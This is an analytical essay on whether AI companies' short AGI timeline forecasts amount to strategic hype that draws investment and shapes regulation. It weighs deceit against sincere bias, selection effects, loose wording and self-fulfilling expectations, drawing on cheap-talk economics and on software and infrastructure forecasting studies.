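# Do AI developers' short timeline forecasts serve to raise money and hold off regulation?

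## The claim and the four statements inside it

Heads of the companies that build the most capable AI models have often forecast that AI will match humans within a few years. Critics say that these forecasts attract investment and shape or delay regulation, and that the companies make them for that reason. On 6 March 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, answered a White House request for ideas on AI policy by writing that "powerful AI systems could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". By powerful AI it meant systems that can equal or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment over a digital connection.

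The accusation came later that year, after Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, gave a budget speech in May 2025. She said "we" had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and now expected it "already next year". The Commission later disclosed that she had relied on statements by the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. More than 70 scientists then asked her to retract the remark, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces their letter, in which they call the executives' words "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence". A Commission spokesperson told RTÉ that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only observing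 that AI had progressed faster than older forecasts expected. The signatories were referring to what the three men say about AI in general, and Anthropic's submission to the White House is a fair sample of that.

### AGI, timelines and developers

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dates the term to 1997, when people contrasted it with "expert systems", programs that follow rules within one narrow field. Companies such as OpenAI began using the term again in the 2010s.

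AI developers do not all mean the same thing by AGI. The essay *AGI Hype* quotes OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The essay also points to leaked OpenAI documents that set a lower standard, performance "comparable to humans across a broad spectrum of tasks". The AI Now Institute cites a press report that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defines AGI as the point at which AI can create $100 billion in profits. Anthropic avoids the term in its submission, and its Nobel standard is higher than any of these. Each forecast has to be read with its own definition, because two executives can name the same year and be forecasting different things, and one executive can keep a date by quietly lowering the standard.

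A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and a short timeline puts that a few years away. The developers are the companies that build the most capable models and the people who speak for them: Altman for OpenAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk for xAI. Huang is a related case because Nvidia mainly sells the chips that developers train on, which gives him much the same interest in the forecasts.

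People in this debate also call short timelines "optimistic". This is misleading because the word describes how early the date is, not how the forecaster feels about it. For example, in November 2026 Eli Lifland, co-founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote that he was "very worried" that people might lose control of their own future within a year, perhaps within three months (The Business Times, *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares*, 2026).

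### Taking the charge apart

The scientists' sentence about marketing runs several claims together. To say that the forecasts lack empirical evidence is to criticise their quality, while to say that profit drives them is to allege a motive. The signatories also made claims about consequences: The National (2025) reported their warning of "a significant speculative bubble to which baseless AI hype is contributing", and their complaint that leaning on technology executives could weaken the Commission's ability to regulate AI companies. Some critics add a claim about what happens once the date has passed. Pulled apart, the charge contains four statements:

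- Comparison: developers forecast AGI earlier than the evidence warrants.
- Effect: the forecasts bring developers money or lighter rules.
- Intent: developers make the forecasts for that purpose.
- Reuse: when the forecasts fail, people use the failure to argue against regulation.

Each statement needs its own kind of evidence. The comparison can be tested against the forecasts of people with less at stake, or against what has happened by the predicted dates. The AI Now Institute points to a 2025 survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. That result is relevant, but it concerns a method and gives no date. Showing an effect requires proof that investors or lawmakers acted differently because of what they heard. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, wrote for the news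 agency AFP that the predictions "help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars" going into computing hardware and energy. He described a plausible link but did not measure it.

Strategic hype is a dishonest forecast, one that a speaker makes earlier or more confident than they really believe in order to gain something from the audience. Whether a forecast counts as strategic hype depends on what the speaker believes, not on how early the predicted date is or whether the forecast turns out right.

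Reuse concerns other people's behaviour as much as the developers', since anyone can quote a missed date. An opponent of regulation can't use a forecast that everyone has forgotten, so reuse is also in tension with another common complaint. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) says "just a few years" is attractive because the date is close enough to tantalise and far enough off that most people will have forgotten it when it comes.

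An invented case shows that some of the four statements can be true while others are false. A founder tells investors in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2029. She believes it, forecasters with no stake in her company also say 2029 based on the same data, and the investors double their investment because of what she said. The statement about effect is true, and the other three are false. If the outside forecasters said 2045 instead, the statement about comparison would also be true, but she would still be honest, only mistaken or carried away.

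Suppose instead that she privately expects AGI in 2045 but says 2029 to close the funding round, and the investors, who have heard such forecasts before, pay only for her current revenue. Intent is then true and effect is false. If the best evidence happens to favour 2029, comparison is also false, because her forecast is sound even though she lied. Suppose 2029 then passes without AGI, and a senator who has never met her quotes her forecast at a hearing and moves to drop a safety bill. This counts as reuse whether she lied, made a mistake, or made a careful forecast that failed.

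### Why benefit does not prove intent

Most versions of the charge infer that because the forecasts help the companies, the companies make them for that purpose. *AGI Hype* works this out more carefully than most, using four cases. Lawmakers can write rules for AGI or for "narrow" AI, meaning tools with well-defined tasks, and AGI either arrives or does not. If AGI never arrives, rules for narrow AI restrict the industry, while rules for AGI let it profit with few guardrails. If AGI does arrive, the paper marks the result for the industry as unclear under both kinds of rule. It concludes that anyone with a stake in the industry would rationally push for policies about AGI.

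But the author finds a clear gain only in the cases where AGI does not arrive. A developer who really thinks that AGI is three years off expects one of the other two cases. The reasoning therefore gives a motive mainly to developers who already doubt their own forecasts, and whether they doubt them is what is in dispute.

The author concedes something close to this, writing that "it is impossible to present evidence on their intentions". That goes too far, because private messages, statements under oath and what people do with their own money are all evidence of what they believe. Incentives alone are much weaker evidence, because sincere and cynical developers have the same ones. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Investors' faith in its forecasts may be worth a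 great deal to the company, but that value doesn't depend on whether Amodei shares their faith.

Developers who forecast short timelines may also be sincere. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on AI futures at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that people who expect a lot from present techniques are more likely to work at the companies pursuing them (a selection effect). A speaker's interests may also bias a belief that he or she sincerely holds (motivated belief). Even some hostile critics allow for sincerity. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect, argues that the technology giants have cultivated a myth of their own genius so successfully that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen blamed "profit-motive and ideology", and people driven by ideology generally believe what they say.

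None of this means that anyone has to take a developer's forecast on trust. *AGI Hype* recommends weighing research from across the field before setting policy, instead of relying on the industry's messaging, and that advice holds even if every executive is sincere.

### Forecasts and the statements that resemble them

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen. Developers also set targets, advertise products and issue warnings, often in the same document, and critics and defenders tend to lump the four together. Anthropic's March 2025 submission contains all four.

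The sentence about late 2026 or 2027 is the forecast. The proposal that the government "build 50 additional gigawatts of power dedicated to the AI industry by 2027" is a target. A target states what someone wants to bring about, so if the country builds only twenty gigawatts, that doesn't make the target a wrong prediction. This target does rely on a forecast, since Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts by 2027. The sales claim is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, was by many benchmarks "the most powerful and capable commercially-available AI system in the world". A customer could already check that claim in 2025.

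The warning concerns the same product, which Anthropic said "demonstrates concerning improvements in its capacity to support aspects of biological weapons development". Warnings are about harm, and they need not carry a date. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the Center for AI Safety's statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and no passing year can show that to be false. (Whether a warning about a product also advertises it is a separate dispute; critics who think so speak of "criti-hype".)

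Even a genuine forecast changes with its wording. In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or early 2027, which gives only the earliest likely date. Its website summary turned this into an expected date, saying "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic also wrote in the submission, without qualification, that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which allows until January 2029. A month earlier, after the AI summit in Paris, it had given the date as "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". In a 2026 essay, Amodei made the forecast conditional, writing that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers add computing power, hold for "only a year or two longer".

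These are one company's statements about one idea, but they would prove wrong at different times. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by mid-2027, the website's version will be wrong, the Paris version could still come true by 2030, and the submission's "could emerge as soon as" will hardly be wrong, so critics looking for a failed forecast will naturally quote the website and defenders will quote the submission.

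Other developers' forecasts are vaguer or blunter. Altman's statement of February 2025, quoted by Barfield, that "systems that start to point to AGI are coming into view" is too vague to check. Musk gives dates. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) counts that as a miss and compares it with Musk's post of 31 August 2026, which again gives the end of the next year as the deadline, this time for superhuman ability at "anything digital". The later forecast therefore changes the predicted ability as well as the date.

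### Who presses the charge and who rejects it

Kristian Kersting of the Technical University of Darmstadt told Barfield that businesses have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) ties the executives' claims to their "financial imperatives". Shrishak and Birhane both signed the von der Leyen letter, which they say has more than 200 signatories. The AI Now Institute calls imminent AGI central to the companies' "sales pitch for investment" and says that it gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* treats talk of existential risk as a deliberate way to shift attention.

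Some investors and officials agree about the motive but disagree about what the companies want from government. Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur who also runs a venture fund, said in October 2026 that frightening claims win publicity, persuade investors and encourage regulators to "crush competition", according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Sacks therefore thinks the talk brings on regulation, while AI Now thinks it prevents it. Both can be right only if they are talking about different laws, or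 if "lighter rules" means rules that burden the speaker less than its smaller rivals.

On the other side, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026) covers a long defence Amodei published in August 2026 of how his company talks about risk and regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks Altman's and Amodei's forecasts may well be too early, but says governments should plan for AGI anyway, as they would for a chance of another pandemic. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the flattest rejection. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false", partly because the leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He links to an October 2013 debate on the dangers of superintelligence in which Amodei took part, when Amodei did not work in technology. This is good evidence that the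 fear is real, but weaker evidence that the dates are sincere, since someone who has worried about AI since 2013 could still tell investors 2027 while believing 2032.

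## How a forecast comes out too early, with and without deceit

A founder who says AGI will arrive in 2027 when the evidence points to 2045 may be lying, but there are four other possible explanations. Her interests may have biased her sincere beliefs. She may have started an AI company because she already expected AGI early. She may have said only that AGI "could come as early as" 2027, and her listeners forgot the qualifier. Or the date may be partly a promise, which becomes more likely to come true as more people invest in it. All five explanations can contribute to the same forecast.

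### Deceit, and what a wary investor does about it

Economists study this kind of lying with models of cheap talk, meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker if they are false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed speaker who sends a message to a hearer, whose response then affects them both. In every equilibrium, a situation in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the speaker reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

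*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a lecture for economics students at MIT, uses a simple model that fits AI forecasts well. Let the nearness of AGI be a number θ between 0 and 1, where 0 means as remote as anyone seriously expects and 1 means imminent. All values are equally likely at the start, so an investor who hears nothing estimates 0.5. The developer knows θ. The investor wants his estimate, a, to be right, and the developer wants it to be 0.1 too high. Each loses the square of the distance between the estimate and the number he wants it to be, which is (θ − a)² for the investor and (θ + 0.1 − a)² for the developer. Each knows what the other wants.

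The developer would not keep reporting θ exactly. If the investor took every number at face value, a developer who knew that θ was 0.5 would say 0.6. The investor would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the developer would say 0.7, and so on until the investor could learn nothing from the numbers.

A vaguer statement does better. Suppose the developer says "soon" whenever θ is above some cutoff x, and "not soon" otherwise. An investor who hears "soon" knows only that θ lies between x and 1, so he estimates the midpoint, (1 + x)/2. If he hears "not soon", he estimates x/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, which means that the estimate she would like, x + 0.1, has to lie halfway between the two that she can get:

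x + 0.1 = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

The solution is x = 0.3. The developer says "soon" whenever nearness exceeds 0.3, which is 70 percent of the time. The investor estimates nearness at 0.65 if he hears "soon" and 0.15 if he hears "not soon". A third term such as "very soon" would not work at this level of bias, because too many developers would want to use it.

The investor estimates 0.65 whenever a developer says "soon", whether she knows that nearness is 0.35 or 0.95. That estimate is almost twice the truth in the first case and far too low in the second, so the discount is largest for developers who really do have startling news. Over all cases the investor's average estimate is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.5, the same as if nobody had spoken. The developer gains nothing on average from her bias and is worse off for it, with an expected loss of about 0.04, against 0.01 if she could bind herself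 to tell the exact truth.

If the bias is b instead of 0.1, the cutoff is ½ − 2b. It reaches zero at b = 0.25, and from there on the developer would say "soon" whatever she knew, so the word conveys no information and the investor's estimate stays at 0.5. Wolitzky notes that talk is equally useless when the speaker wants the highest possible estimate regardless of the truth. That is arguably closer to the case of a founder trying to close a funding round, since it's hard to see why she would want investors to be only slightly too hopeful.

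A speaker with a stake in one question can still be informative about others. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller doesn't care which one she sells, so the buyer can believe her when she says which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, unless a developer sells a programming tool, her claim that AI will master programming before law may deserve more attention than her date for AGI.

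A rational investor who knows the speaker's interests therefore discounts the forecast, and on average it doesn't mislead him. So anyone who thinks that developers raise money by deceit has to assume that some investors discount too little, or don't know how much the speaker stands to gain.

### Who fails to discount

Some people believe sellers who have a reason to exaggerate, at least in laboratory experiments. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017), a survey of experiments, describes a market that Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz set up. Sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality and could tell buyers anything they liked. In theory, the two sides' interests conflicted so sharply that buyers should have ignored the sellers and trade should have collapsed. Instead, buyers believed over-optimistic statements and often bid more than the asset was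 worth.

Cai and Wang ran a different game, again with a conflict of interest strong enough that what speakers said should have told hearers nothing. They found hearers "excessively credulous", in Blume and colleagues' words, but also speakers more truthful than the theory predicts. In a third experiment, speakers became less truthful with practice. By the end of forty rounds, nearly all of them either recommended whatever paid them best or imitated someone in a different position to hide their own.

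These results support both sides of the argument about AI. People are too quick to believe speakers who have a stake in being believed, but those speakers lie less than they could, at least until they learn how much they can gain by lying. The effect may be a different size in venture capital, where investors have heard many pitches and have far more to lose than participants in an experiment.

Real audiences also include both wary and trusting people. Blume and colleagues report a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which some hearers take statements literally, so speakers routinely exaggerate. Sophisticated hearers know how much to correct for this and recover the truth, while literal-minded hearers believe the exaggerated claim. A venture capitalist might hear 2027 and privately assume 2035, but a newspaper that quotes the founder will print 2027, and an official who reads it will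 see that date without the investor's correction.

A public forecast reaches investors and regulators at the same time, which can make lying more or less attractive. Farrell and Gibbons, whose work the survey also covers, showed that adding a second audience sometimes makes honesty possible where it was not before, and sometimes destroys it. Suppose the developer who wants investors to overestimate nearness by 0.1 also wants regulators to underestimate it by 0.1, because she fears they will act if they think AGI is close. If both audiences hear the same statement and matter equally to her, these incentives cancel out and she does best by telling the truth. If she instead expects a short timeline to bring lighter rules as well as money, she wants both audiences to overestimate nearness and is as tempted to exaggerate as before. The critics' claim that short timelines hold off regulation therefore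 matters for intent as well as effect, because developers have less reason to lie if it is false.

The model also assumes that lying carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as one end of a range, with claims that hearers can verify at the other. A remark about 2027 on a podcast is near the no-penalty end, but the same remark in a document that investors can sue over is not. A speaker who expects to be asked about the remark in 2028 may also hold back. Such penalties limit exaggeration without necessarily stopping it.

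### Sincere belief that interest has shaped

A motivated believer doesn't say anything she thinks is false. The distortion happens earlier, when she decides which evidence to trust. She may look for flaws in a disappointing result but accept an encouraging one without the same scrutiny, or she may require only that good news be plausible while refusing to believe bad news until the evidence rules out any alternative.

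Small differences like this add up. Suppose a founder starts with even odds that AGI will arrive by 2030 and then reads ten studies of equal quality. Five should double the odds and five should halve them, so a neutral reader would end where she began, at 50 percent. The founder accepts the five encouraging studies in full but finds some fault with each of the others, so each of those cuts her odds by a factor of only 1.4 (the square root of 2) instead of 2. She finishes with odds of about 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent, without having ignored a study or stated a belief she didn't hold.

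Someone who wants an early date for AGI can pick a respectable forecasting method that gives one. Prediction markets, and models that project from trends in computing power, put AGI in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of experts has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. The wording of the question matters too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, reports that framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. The field also has no record of resolved AGI forecasts that would show forecasters how far off their judgement tends to be.

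None of this proves that any particular executive has fooled herself, and critics can fool themselves in the same way. A professor who has spent a career arguing that machines can't reason has something to lose if they can, and may find fault with studies that report progress just as easily.

For the hearer, sincere bias is easier to handle than deceit. If a developer honestly believes that nearness is 0.1 higher than it is, and says so, an investor who knows the size of her bias can subtract 0.1 and arrive at the truth. She won't respond by inflating her next statement, because she isn't trying to influence him. But nobody tells him the size of the bias, and she doesn't know it herself. Because a sincere forecast can still be biased, proof of sincerity settles less than defenders sometimes suggest. A founder who gives the same date to her family as to her investors, and keeps her own savings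 in the company, has shown that she believes it, but she may be giving them all the same mistaken date. Comparing her words with her deeds can distinguish her from a liar, but not from someone who has weighed the evidence well. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose future they predict, which makes sense as a guard against both deceit and sincere bias.

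### Who becomes a founder

An early forecast can also come from a group of people in whom interest has distorted nothing. Suppose someone had asked every AI researcher in 2015 when AGI would arrive, and the answers followed a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation of 12 years. Suppose also that only the researchers who expected AGI before 2033 thought it worth founding a company to build it. The year 2033 is one standard deviation below the mean, so about 16 percent of researchers qualify. The average date in that part of the curve is

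2045 − 12 × φ(1)/Φ(−1) = 2045 − 12 × (0.242/0.159) ≈ 2027

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ the share of it lying below a given point. The founders, then, say 2027 on average, eighteen years earlier than their profession, although every one of them is reporting exactly what he or she thought before there was a company to promote. (The curve also gives a few people dates before 2015, which is absurd, but removing them changes the average by less than a year.)

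The cutoff needn't be so strict. If everyone in the half of the profession with the earlier forecasts founded companies, their average forecast would still be about 2035, ten years earlier than the field's. Later filters can also favor early forecasts. A founder with an early date may find it easier to recruit people who share it, and reporters looking for a headline will probably call the founder with the earliest date.

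This is the selection effect that Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows that a gap of eighteen years could arise without any incentive. Critics who infer a motive from the gap alone have to rule out selection first.

It doesn't show that the founders are wrong, either. If researchers' forecasts differ mainly because of temperament or luck, the earliest ones are mostly too early, and so founders will be too early as a group, but if the people who made them saw something their colleagues missed, founders may be closer to the truth than the profession is. Sarma and colleagues give some evidence for temperament when they write that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. But this also suggests that real organisations don't select people by their forecasts as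 cleanly as the calculation assumes, since people with late dates evidently work beside people with early ones.

An outsider can correct for selection by surveying AI researchers in general instead of only those who chose to build AGI. This doesn't remove a bias that the whole field shares, and AI researchers as a group presumably expect more of AI than people who chose another subject.

### Loose wording

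A careful forecaster gives a range of dates with a probability for each, but in conversation people reduce the range to one year. Suppose a forecaster thinks in 2026 that AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030, a 50 percent chance by 2045 and a 90 percent chance by 2080. She can truthfully say that it "could come as early as 2030". If her listener remembers that she "expects AGI in 2030", he has her expecting it fifteen years earlier than her 50 percent date, though she hasn't changed her mind. Anthropic made a similar change to its own forecast when it replaced "could emerge as soon as" with "we expect" on its website.

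*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) collects further examples. In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, or much later. In May 2025 von der Leyen said "already next year", which matches his earliest date and omits the possibility of a much later one, though she may not have had that passage in mind.

The month before, in September 2024, Altman had said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. That phrase covers a range of at least eight years, since two thousand days from then ends in March 2030 and five thousand ends in June 2038. But counting in days makes the forecast sound close and rather exact.

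The speaker and the listener may also have different events in mind. The expert survey with the 2047 median also asked when labour would be fully automated, which requires employers to actually use the machines, and the median answer was 2116.

Speakers may choose loose words on purpose. Blume and Board call a speaker "intentionally vague" when the hearer, knowing how the speaker uses words, would have been better off with a different message. A founder who says "as early as" so that listeners will hear "probably" comes close to deceit, even if each sentence is defensible. But vagueness alone doesn't prove deceit. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a wary hearer wouldn't believe anything more precise than a rough "soon" from a speaker with a stake in the matter. And an honest forecaster who is unsure ought to sound unsure.

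### Promises that help to bring about what they promise

Sociologists of technology point out that forecasts also change what happens, whereas the routes so far treat the arrival of AGI as a fact that forecasters get right or wrong. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes the sociology of expectations as the study of how people in science and technology informally produce and circulate expectations. A group of European scholars gave the field a common framework, among them Harro van Lente, who co-wrote the editorial *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) argue that ventures in science depend on expectations for momentum, above all before there is a product to sell, when somebody has to keep investing in something whose value has yet to be demonstrated.

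A forecast could bring AGI forward by attracting investment. Suppose AGI needs a fixed amount of computing that costs $4 trillion, and the industry spends $200 billion a year from 2026. At that rate, AGI arrives in 2046. If a founder announces that it will arrive in 2031, and investors believe her and raise spending to $800 billion a year, it does arrive in 2031. Both forecasts were sound given their assumptions about what investors would do. A founder who says 2031 and an outsider who says 2046 may agree on every technical question and differ only on how much money is coming. The founder is sincere if she expects investors to believe her.

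Such a promise can also partly succeed. If investors only double their spending, to $400 billion, AGI comes in 2036, five years later than the founder forecast but ten years earlier than it would have come without her forecast. If AGI instead requires an idea that more spending can't produce, the extra money may change nothing, and her forecast is simply wrong. Whether such a forecast can bring AGI closer therefore depends largely on whether computing power is what limits AI progress, which is one of the main things forecasters disagree about.

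Sarma and colleagues include this feedback, which they call reflexivity, among the limits of current forecasting methods. It also complicates their use of capital investment as a real signal, which they justify by saying that investors make informed bets with their own money. If investors bet because they heard the developers' forecasts, their investment isn't independent evidence, and anyone who cites both the forecasts and the spending is partly counting the forecasts twice.

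Belsunces Gonçalves builds a much harsher theory on the same foundation. Ordinary hype gathers around a product, lasts a short time and ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined point in the future, which makes it "nearly impossible to verify in the present". Drawing on van Lente and two co-authors, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that a technology with broad, ill-defined uses can survive a disappointment because its promoters can rebrand it, whereas one with a narrow use, such as insulin, has more trouble recovering. It is unclear what AGI is, what it is for, when it will come and how it will make money. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that venture capitalists gain from this vagueness and openly encourage founders to overpromise.

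The theory explains well why people so rarely give up a forecast when its date passes. It fits the disputed forecasts less well, since many of them name a year, which can pass. Belsunces Gonçalves writes of an "ever-receding technological horizon", but the dates in the paper's own quotations from one company don't recede. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, then seventeen years away. In June 2025 his co-founder Hassabis said that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030", by then less than five years away. Two statements by two people are thin evidence, but they look more like a long-held belief than a date that keeps moving back.

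If a promise is too vague to fail, it is equally hard to show that it was hype. Belsunces Gonçalves says that the success of ChatGPT "blurred the line between fiction and fact" and so fuelled the hype. Progress therefore counts in favour of the theory of deep hype, but a lack of progress would too. Hopeful and frightening statements both qualify as deep hype, as do near and distant dates. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", but elsewhere treats feasibility as an open controversy. A developer accused on these terms could answer the charge by building AGI, but has no other obvious way to do so.

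The paper's claim that shifts in timelines "often reflect funding cycles" is its most useful, because it could be tested and found false. If it is true, executives should forecast earlier dates in the weeks before a funding round and later ones afterwards, while forecasters who aren't raising money should keep their dates the same. Belsunces Gonçalves quotes forecasts from 2011 to 2025 and mentions some very large investments in OpenAI, but never compares their timing.

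## How deliberate over-optimism is tested

Researchers cannot observe what a forecaster privately believes, and one who has lied to raise money is unlikely to admit it. A test for deceit therefore has to rely on behavior that differs between liars and sincere forecasters.

A public forecast is rarely good evidence of deceit. Suppose a founder who doubts that AGI is near but needs money has a 90 percent chance of saying 2027 on stage, and a founder who expects it in 2027 has the same chance. Hearing the forecast then doesn't change the odds of deceit. But suppose a reporter obtains a memo in which the founder plans her company's finances around AGI in 2040. If a liar would write such a memo 60 percent of the time and a sincere founder 5 percent of the time, the memo multiplies the odds of deceit by twelve. Odds of one to four would become three to one.

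The table applies the same reasoning to six tests.

| Test | Strategic hype predicts | Motivated belief predicts | A selection effect predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders against outsiders | Insiders give earlier dates | Insiders give earlier dates | Insiders give earlier dates |
| Public against private statements | Private dates are later | The dates match | The dates match |
| Before and after the speaker gained a stake | Public dates move earlier, private dates don't | Public and private dates both move earlier | No change, because the dates were early from the start |
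| Errors all in one direction | Too early for as long as it pays | Too early, improving only slowly | Too early, unless the founders saw something their colleagues missed |
| Costly acts | The speaker acts as if AGI were further off than she says | The speaker acts on the date she gives | The speaker acts on the date she gives |
| Timing around fundraising | Earlier dates before a round, later ones after it | Perhaps earlier dates while she is pitching, in private too | No change except in response to news |

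Comparing insiders' forecasts with outsiders' is the easiest of these tests to run, but it can't identify motive because all three explanations predict the same result. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public forecasts of human-level AI, researchers who work on AGI are more optimistic than other AI researchers. Comparing developers' forecasts with those in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of experts, has the same limit.

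Private statements and costly acts, such as giving up shares, are the best evidence of whether a forecaster is sincere, but outsiders seldom see the private statements. Comparing forecasts from before and after AI leaders had something to gain is hard because few of them named a date beforehand. Legg's 2011 forecast, for example, came a year after he co-founded DeepMind.

The predicted date of human-level AI was already receding before OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic existed. AI Impacts found that forecasters before 2000 put human-level AI about as many years ahead as forecasters after 2000 did. So although critics also treat a receding date as a sign of hype, this pattern alone can't show that fundraising causes it.

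### Software that shipped late

Researchers in other fields have better data on the same problem, because a program ships or a railway opens within a few years and anyone can then compare the forecast with the outcome.

In the software industry, "vaporware" means products that companies announce long before they can deliver them. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies announced before launch between 1985 and 1995. They found that 47 percent came out more than three months late, and argued that some companies had deliberately misled the market to discourage rivals.

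Delays alone don't show deliberate over-optimism. When the Standish Group surveyed 8,000 American software projects in 1995, 84 percent had missed their deadline, their budget or some of their planned features, and most of those projects presumably had no rival to deter. To infer intent, researchers have to show that the companies with the most to gain were the ones that announced too early.

Theories disagree about which companies benefit from vaporware. The established view is that dominant firms use it to keep competitors out. Bao (2008), in *Vaporware*, argues that this overlooks the firm's existing customers. An announcement may persuade people to wait instead of buying a rival's product, but the firm's own customers may wait too, and a dominant firm has more of them to lose. In Bao's model, vaporware is profitable only for a firm with a small market share and a new product that is a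 large improvement. A market leader's late product would therefore look like strategy under the established view but like an ordinary delay under Bao's.

Lying about a launch date can also be expensive. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed their launch dates and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by 5.25 percent on average. An executive who misses a predicted date for AGI probably loses less, because no customers are waiting for delivery.

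### Railways that cost too much

The best-known attempt to prove lying from forecast errors comes from transport planning. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, studied 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in twenty countries, together worth $90 billion. They compared each project's budget when the decision to build was made with its final construction cost, adjusted for inflation.

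The projects ran over budget 86 percent of the time and on average cost 28 percent more than forecast. The average overrun was 45 percent for rail projects, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Overruns were no smaller in recent projects than in those from seventy years earlier.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues then ruled out other explanations. If the forecasters had simply made mistakes, their estimates would have been too high about as often as too low, and would have improved as methods got better. If they had been sincere optimists, they would have learned from decades of overruns. None of this happened, so the researchers concluded that lying was the best explanation, because a low estimate helps to get a project approved and the forecaster is rarely punished for it.

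Project promoters object to using the early estimate as the baseline, because early estimates are bound to be rough and projects often change before they open. Planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line, for instance, added safer crossings, pavements and fences, so the finished line was a different and better project. According to the study, officials had only the early estimate when they made their decision, and promoters often leave out foreseeable costs on purpose and add them later. Another argument in the study is that estimates that were merely rough would be too low in some cases and too high in others. The dispute went on for years, and *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021) lists a reply to critics that Flyvbjerg and twelve co-authors published in 2019.

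A harder problem is that overruns can appear even when every estimate is honest and unbiased. A government might choose among four rail routes, each of which would cost $100 million. Each engineer's estimate is equally likely to be $80 million or $120 million, so the estimates are right on average. But the government builds the route with the lowest estimate, and at least one of the four will be $80 million 15 times in 16, so about 94 percent of the railways it builds will go over budget. This will continue for as long as it chooses this way, however skilled the engineers become. The effect is hard to distinguish from lying in a study that looks only at projects somebody chose to build. Investors who back whichever founder gives the earliest date for AGI are choosing in much the same way.

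The argument against sincere optimism is also weaker than it looks. Planners who suffer no penalty for a low estimate have little reason to lie less, but also little reason to question their own optimism. The study does not claim final proof. Its most direct evidence of intent comes from interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American transit planners, engineers and economists told him they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. One planner said he had repeatedly lowered a project's costs and raised its passenger numbers to please an elected official. Wachs spoke to people from only a small number of projects and acknowledged that his evidence was mostly circumstantial.

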